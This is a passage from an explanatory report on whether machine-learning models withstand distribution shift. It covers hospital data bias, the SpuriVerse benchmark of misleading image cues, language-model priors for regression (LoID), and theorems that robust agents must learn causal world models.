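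Hospitals have no source of data comparable to the web. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, warn that collecting more data from the same sources doesn't correct a systematic bias. If elderly people rarely join studies, a study ten times the size will still underrepresent them. They also criticise the practice of recruiting very similar participants for clinical research, because predictive models need variety.

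Their own experiment nevertheless partly supports relying on data rather than corrections. They predicted who smokes among participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, after training on 90,000 people whose ages differed from those of the people in the test. Boosted trees beat a linear model with or without this age shift. Removing the influence of age from the inputs, a plausible use of domain knowledge, made the predictions worse in every case. Giving more weight to training participants whose ages matched the test group helped the linear model but harmed the trees. The trees had probably learned the relation well enough at all ages, so the correction only added noise. In Dresden, however, Bohlen and colleagues found that the simplest model lost the fewest points, so flexibility doesn't help with every shift.

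### Misleading cues

A model trained on varied data might still learn misleading associations. A vision-language model answers questions about images, and if most people with umbrellas in its training images are standing in the rain, it may report rain when someone holds an umbrella in sunshine. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in models trained on very large and varied collections.

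The SpuriVerse benchmark started from 55,911 multiple-choice questions about real images, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 11,225 wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cases. The final benchmark consists of the 124 original questions and, for each, the ten generated images with the cue.

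All 15 models tested did worse than chance on the original images. The best scored 37.9%, while random guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. On the generated images with misleading cues, the best score was 51.5%.

The scores on the original images exaggerate the weakness, because Yang and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and any model that makes similar mistakes will do badly on them. The generated images give a fairer comparison, although the selection affects them too. Neither set shows how common the problem is. The 124 confirmed cases are about 0.2% of the original questions, but this is a low estimate, because the search covered only GPT-4o's errors and relied on GPT-4o to propose the explanation.

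Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models (trained them further) on a modest number of examples and tested them on cues that were not in those examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading images | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
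| Ordinary images | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading images | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary ones | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on varied misleading cues more than doubled Qwen's score on cues it hadn't been trained on, but lowered its score on ordinary images by 14 points. On these figures, fine-tuning raises Qwen's average accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the images it is used on contain a misleading cue. Yang and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and look at the whole scene, and the loss as evidence that shortcuts normally contribute to accuracy. But the most obvious answer was wrong in every generated image used for fine-tuning, so the models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would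 also lower their scores on ordinary images, where the obvious answer is usually right.

Adding a warning to the prompt took less effort than fine-tuning. When the researchers told the models that an image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe these before answering, GPT-4o's score on the original misleading images rose from 16% to 42%, while its score on ordinary images fell only from 80% to 79%. Qwen reached 52% on the misleading images, well short of what fine-tuning achieved. The warning contains human knowledge about how models fail, but none about umbrellas or any other subject.

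### Learning an unfamiliar rule

The models in SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier, and general-purpose models have since improved sharply at another kind of unfamiliar problem. Each task in the benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from task to task, so remembering old answers doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3. In July 2026, *GPT-5.6 Series* (ARC Prize Foundation) reported 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models of this kind can now infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

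Moving a model to a new hospital differs from giving it an ARC task, which comes with noise-free worked examples of a new rule and explicitly requires finding that rule. In the lactate example, the equivalent would be receiving a few patients from hospital B whose lactate is exactly s times their severity. One such patient with a nonzero reading would be enough to find s. A model moved to hospital B usually gets no outcomes and no indication that s has changed from 1 to −1, so it applies the old rule and gives wrong answers.

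Developers can also prepare for ARC more easily than for a new hospital. Each ARC rule is new, but the format is known and they can practise on many similar puzzles, so in a sense the new tasks come from a familiar family. Developers have no comparable supply of hospitals to practise on. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that a model would adapt well if hospital B supplied clear examples, but it is weak evidence that the model would adapt well without them.

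### Text as a carrier of domain knowledge

Another advantage of large language models over a model trained on hospital records is that they are trained on medical writing. Records of severity and lactate alone could not settle which of the two causes the other, but a textbook sentence explaining that lactate rises because of the sepsis can. Medical text also reports trials, which are interventions, and discusses what would have happened to patients under other treatment.

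Pearl exempts systems trained on text from his limits on learning from data because the causal information in text comes from people who ran experiments or reasoned about causes. What the model learns is therefore only as good as what those people wrote. A textbook may be out of date, and it is unlikely to mention how Dresden records oxygen.

Sutton is also unsure whether language models illustrate his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they exploit massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, which would be another example of knowledge-based methods losing. He objects that a language model learns what a person would say about the world, not what will happen in it. This matters less than it might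 seem for the sepsis question, because doctors also describe what happened when somebody lowered lactate.

Researchers have begun to take this knowledge out of language models and use it to correct unrepresentative data. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) describe a method called LoID, which works for linear and logistic regression. For each input, it gives a language model the beginning of a sentence such as "The impact of age on stroke is", and reads off the probabilities that the next word is "positive" or "negative". The score for one phrasing is

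log(P(positive) / P(negative)).

LoID repeats this with several phrasings. It uses the average score as the expected coefficient of that input and the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Suppose three phrasings make "positive" two, four and eight times as likely as "negative". The scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the coefficient's prior has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7. In logistic regression, a coefficient of 1.4 means the odds of a stroke quadruple with each standard deviation increase in age.

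The prior matters most when the data provide little information. If a hospital's records cover only a narrow range of ages, the coefficient estimated from them might be 0, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Combining this estimate with the prior gives the prior four times the weight of the data, and the combined coefficient is about 1.1. The model would then predict a higher risk for older patients, even though the hospital had very few of them.

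Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested LoID, which uses a language model's knowledge, on 15 real datasets, 14 of them public. They removed certain categories or ranges from the training data, then tested on the full population. LoID outperformed a regression trained on the same skewed data on 13 datasets, and on average it recovered 42% of the performance lost because of the skew.

This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The shifts were artificial and mainly changed which people were in the data, and the researchers chose datasets on which a limited or skewed sample did measurable harm. The language model may also have read analyses of the public datasets. It could not have read analyses of the one private dataset, which covers the recurrence of head and neck cancer in 508 patients.

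The scoring rule also confuses certainty with size, because the probability of a word reflects how sure the language model is about the direction of an effect, not how large the effect is. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 99% in every phrasing, LoID expects a coefficient of 4.6, which multiplies the odds by 99 for each standard deviation, however small the real effect. "Positive" can also mean "good", so a model may call the impact of exercise on heart disease positive although exercise lowers the risk. Careful phrasing can reduce this problem. Data can correct some of the errors, but only for the kinds of patients they include.

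A hospital can use a general-purpose model without supplying a graph, an equation or a list of causes, but a model trained on text does not work without domain input. This report defines domain knowledge as what people know apart from the training data, and a language model's training data consist largely of what people know. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues accepted only datasets whose columns have meaningful names, since a language model can't connect a column called x7 to anything in its training text. Removing the names would therefore be a simple test of how much a general-purpose model's performance depends on knowledge from text. TabPFN's performance should drop little or not at all, because its practice tables contain no medicine.

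CLIP is a better example of robustness without domain knowledge. People who knew what was in the pictures wrote its captions, but in Fang and colleagues' experiments a network trained without a language model was about as robust. People contributed to CLIP's accuracy on sketches mainly by drawing sketches and putting them on the web for their own purposes.

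## Must a robust system have learned a causal model anyway?

A model that was not given a causal graph, such as CLIP, can still learn causal structure in training, as Schölkopf and colleagues hoped. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture and training. An agent is a system that chooses among options and receives a score, the utility, which depends on its choice and on the state of the environment. A classifier is an agent whose options are the labels. An agent's regret is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible choices in the same environment.

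Pearl had long claimed something similar. His work with Bareinboim shows what causal knowledge transfer requires when the only assumptions available are causal. Richens and Everitt point out that neural networks have other inductive biases, which might have been enough without causal knowledge. Their proof therefore assumes nothing about how the agent makes its choices.

### Reading a probability off a choice

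Suppose a system decides whether each patient with sepsis goes to intensive care or to an ordinary ward. Intensive care is worth 80 points more than the ward if the sepsis is severe, and 20 points less if it is mild, because it takes a bed from another patient. For now, the system gets no measurements. In this hospital 30% of cases are severe, so intensive care has an expected advantage of 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 points, and a system with no regret sends everyone there.

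An observer who knows the points but not the 30% can work it out from the system's choices. One choice is not enough, because intensive care is the better option for any share above 20%. The observer therefore mixes two conditions. With probability q, a patient comes from the hospital as it is. Otherwise, somebody has intervened to make the sepsis mild. The observer tells the system the value of q but not which patients are which. The expected advantage of intensive care is now

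10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20,

so the system's choice flips at q = 2/3. The observer sees the flip, writes p for the unknown share of severe cases, and solves

q × (80p − 20(1 − p)) − 20(1 − q) = 0.

This simplifies to p = 0.2/q, which is 0.3.

The same method can reveal causes. Suppose that 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones have high lactate, so 63% of the patients with high lactate are severely ill. The observer replaces the first condition with an intervention that sets everyone's lactate to high. If sepsis raises lactate, the intervention does not affect severity, so the share of severe cases stays at 30% and the choice still flips at q = 0.67. If high lactate worsened sepsis, the share would rise to 63% and the choice would flip at q = 0.32. The hospital's records fit both explanations equally well, but a system with no regret must choose according to the true one.

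Richens and Everitt repeat this step for every variable that affects the utility, directly or through other variables. Each time, they fix all the variables but one and work out how that one depends on the rest, until they have the whole graph and every mechanism in it. The observer needs only the agent's choices and the utility function, not measurements of the variables. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find choices with low regret. They tested the extraction on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, so the test is not evidence that any trained network meets the theorem's conditions.

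### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interventions that change a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing lactate at 3, adding 3 units to every reading or turning every yes into a no. The agent needs low regret under all such interventions on all the relevant variables, including hidden ones, under every mixture of these interventions, and when some of its inputs are missing. Transferring a model between two hospitals tests far less than this. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have learned some causal relations but not all.

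The agent knows which intervention is in force. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

The theorem requires low regret, and a model can fail to meet that condition even when its shift gap is zero. The earlier causal predictor, for example, uses weak defences, X₁, and ignores lactate. If a laboratory's lactate readings become 3 units too high, the predictor's squared error stays at 1, so its shift gap is zero. A predictor that took account of the offset could subtract 3, use both inputs and have an error of 0.5, so the causal predictor has a regret of 0.5. Using the causal predictor also doesn't require knowing how sepsis affects lactate.

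If the agent has some regret, the observer recovers only an approximation of the causal model. If the sepsis system may lose up to 2 points per patient, its choice can flip anywhere between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73, and the observer's estimate of the share of severe cases can range from 27% to 33%. With a regret of 4 points, the range is 25% to 38%. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. A system that may lose 10 points could send everyone to the ward throughout this test, and the observer would learn only that the share is at most 30%.

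The theorem assumes that the decision does not alter the variables its score depends on. Choosing a ward meets this assumption, because the choice cannot change how ill the patient was on arrival. Prediction and classification meet it too. Treating a patient over several days does not, because each treatment changes the condition that the next one must address. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, since this assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The theorem also assumes that the best choice depends on the environment. If the ward were best for every patient, an agent could have no regret without knowing anything about sepsis. Even when both assumptions hold, there are exceptions in a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but not their average.

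The theorem also implies that no training method can turn a hospital's records of sepsis and lactate alone into a system with no regret under all these interventions. An observer could work out from such a system which of the two causes the other, so the records would have to contain the answer, but they fit both explanations. Training would need an added assumption or data of another kind, however many records the hospital has.

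### Many goals instead of many environments

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must repair a machine itself or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which is more likely to succeed.

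The proof uses such choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose that a repair step works 30% of the time. Before making ten attempts, the robot must commit to either at most k successes or more than k. For k = 2, it has a 62% chance of more than two successes, so it should choose "more". For k = 3, it has a 65% chance of at most three, so it should choose "at most". A formula in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the point where the choice switches to estimate the step's success rate at 25%. With 100 attempts, the estimate is 29.5%.

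Suppose the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.07. The probability can be estimated just as precisely from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, if that agent can handle nine times as many sub-goals. But an agent that aims only at the next state can be optimal even though the probabilities cannot be estimated from its choices.

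This result is less relevant to distribution shift than the 2024 theorem because it assumes a fixed environment. The recovered model predicts what each action leads to, but Nayebi points out that it does not generally determine the causal relations between parts of the same state. If none of an agent's actions changed lactate directly, it could plan treatments well in one hospital without its choices revealing whether sepsis raises lactate or lactate worsens sepsis. That relation matters when a new hospital measures lactate differently.

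An agent with only one goal reveals much less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a reward depending on the state. They assume that the observer initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign an action to each state. By symmetry, each assignment is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is best therefore rules out all but 1/1,024 of the possible environments, which amounts to 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no answers. The environment has 180 unknown probabilities, so almost everything about it remains unknown. For n states and m actions, the best assignment provides n log₂ m bits, whatever the reward, provided that some states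 earn more than others.

Harwood and colleagues' result covers only perfectly optimal agents that have no memory and never choose at random. Even so, it fits the view, described in *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, that training on reward preserves only what an agent needs to choose actions. Developers train many systems for one objective in a few environments, and none of these theorems gives a reason to expect such a system to have learned a full causal model.

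Nayebi's theorems apply to more realistic agents, because they require low regret only on average over a set of tasks and allow agents that sometimes choose at random. If one bet wins 80% of the time and the opposite bet 20%, an agent that picks the wrong one in a share w of cases has a regret of 0.75w. A regret of 3% then allows wrong bets in at most 4% of cases. If the chances are 51% and 49%, the same regret allows wrong bets in about three quarters of cases, so an observer learns little from bets that are nearly even.

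Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. Suppose two patients have the same readings today, but one has been improving and the other getting worse, so a bet that the first will improve tomorrow and a bet that the second will get worse are both nearly certain to win. An agent whose memory is the same for both patients must bet wrongly on one of them. Low regret therefore requires a memory that distinguishes them, but only if the tasks include such bets. More generally, what an agent must have learned depends on the tasks. Even an agent that recovered the transition probabilities perfectly could not answer counterfactual questions from them alone.

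### What is inside the system

These theorems concern information that an observer could extract from an agent's choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the causal model internally. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same reservation about an older result from control theory. An optimal controller is equivalent to one that reconstructs a model of the system and then acts on it, but the controller itself need not do this. An enormous table that lists the best choice for every intervention would satisfy Richens and Everitt's theorem. Few people would call the table a causal model, although filling it in would have required one, or a great many experiments.

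Researchers can look inside trained networks directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt describe how the network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the legal moves depend on the position of every piece, so the network needs to keep track of the board to predict them well.

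Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a different result in 2025 with planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law and differed from one set of solar systems to another. They concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb that did not carry over to new tasks.

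The two results are compatible, because predicting ordinary orbits does not require Newton's law. Kepler described the shapes and timing of orbits accurately without any notion of gravitational force. The law is needed to predict the effects of an intervention. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would drift away and never return, but a model that had learned only the usual shapes would predict that it kept orbiting. The transformer's training contained no such interventions, so it could reach a low error without learning the mechanism.

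Fine-tuning may fail to reveal a law that the network contains in some form, so the orbit result is weaker evidence that the law is absent than it may seem. Finding causal information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it, which weakens the evidence from TabPFN. Altering the representation, as in the Othello experiment, is a stronger test of whether the network uses it. Richens and Everitt's method does not require looking inside the network, but it works only on a system that is already robust.

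### What each side can claim

The theorem gives the causal side a better argument than it had. Under its conditions, smooth functions and large datasets cannot replace causal knowledge, because a causal model could be extracted from any system that met those conditions. Richens and Everitt argue that this justifies research on causal representations. The theorem does not show that existing methods for learning such representations are the way to build a robust system. It also does not support Pearl's claim that people must supply the model, because it holds for any kind of training.

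Supporters of general-purpose models can also use the theorem. If robust systems must have learned a causal model, a system that becomes robust through training will have learned one without anyone having to draw the causal graph first. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn causal models, but they add that the incentive is not enough if the training data do not determine the causal structure.

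Neither side can yet apply the theorem to current models, because nobody has shown that any of them meets its conditions. The usual tests do not measure regret. The Boston models, for instance, could have performed worse in Dresden partly because patients there are harder to predict, even for a model trained on them. But the vision-language models of 2025 and earlier that misread images with misleading cues clearly had high regret, since the questions about those images have correct answers.

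A hospital may also need much less robustness than the theorem assumes. In the lactate example, the predictor that uses lactate still beat the causal one after a moderate shift. Someone who expects only moderate shifts can do well without knowing which variable causes which, but low regret under any intervention requires data that determine the causal structure, for example from trials.
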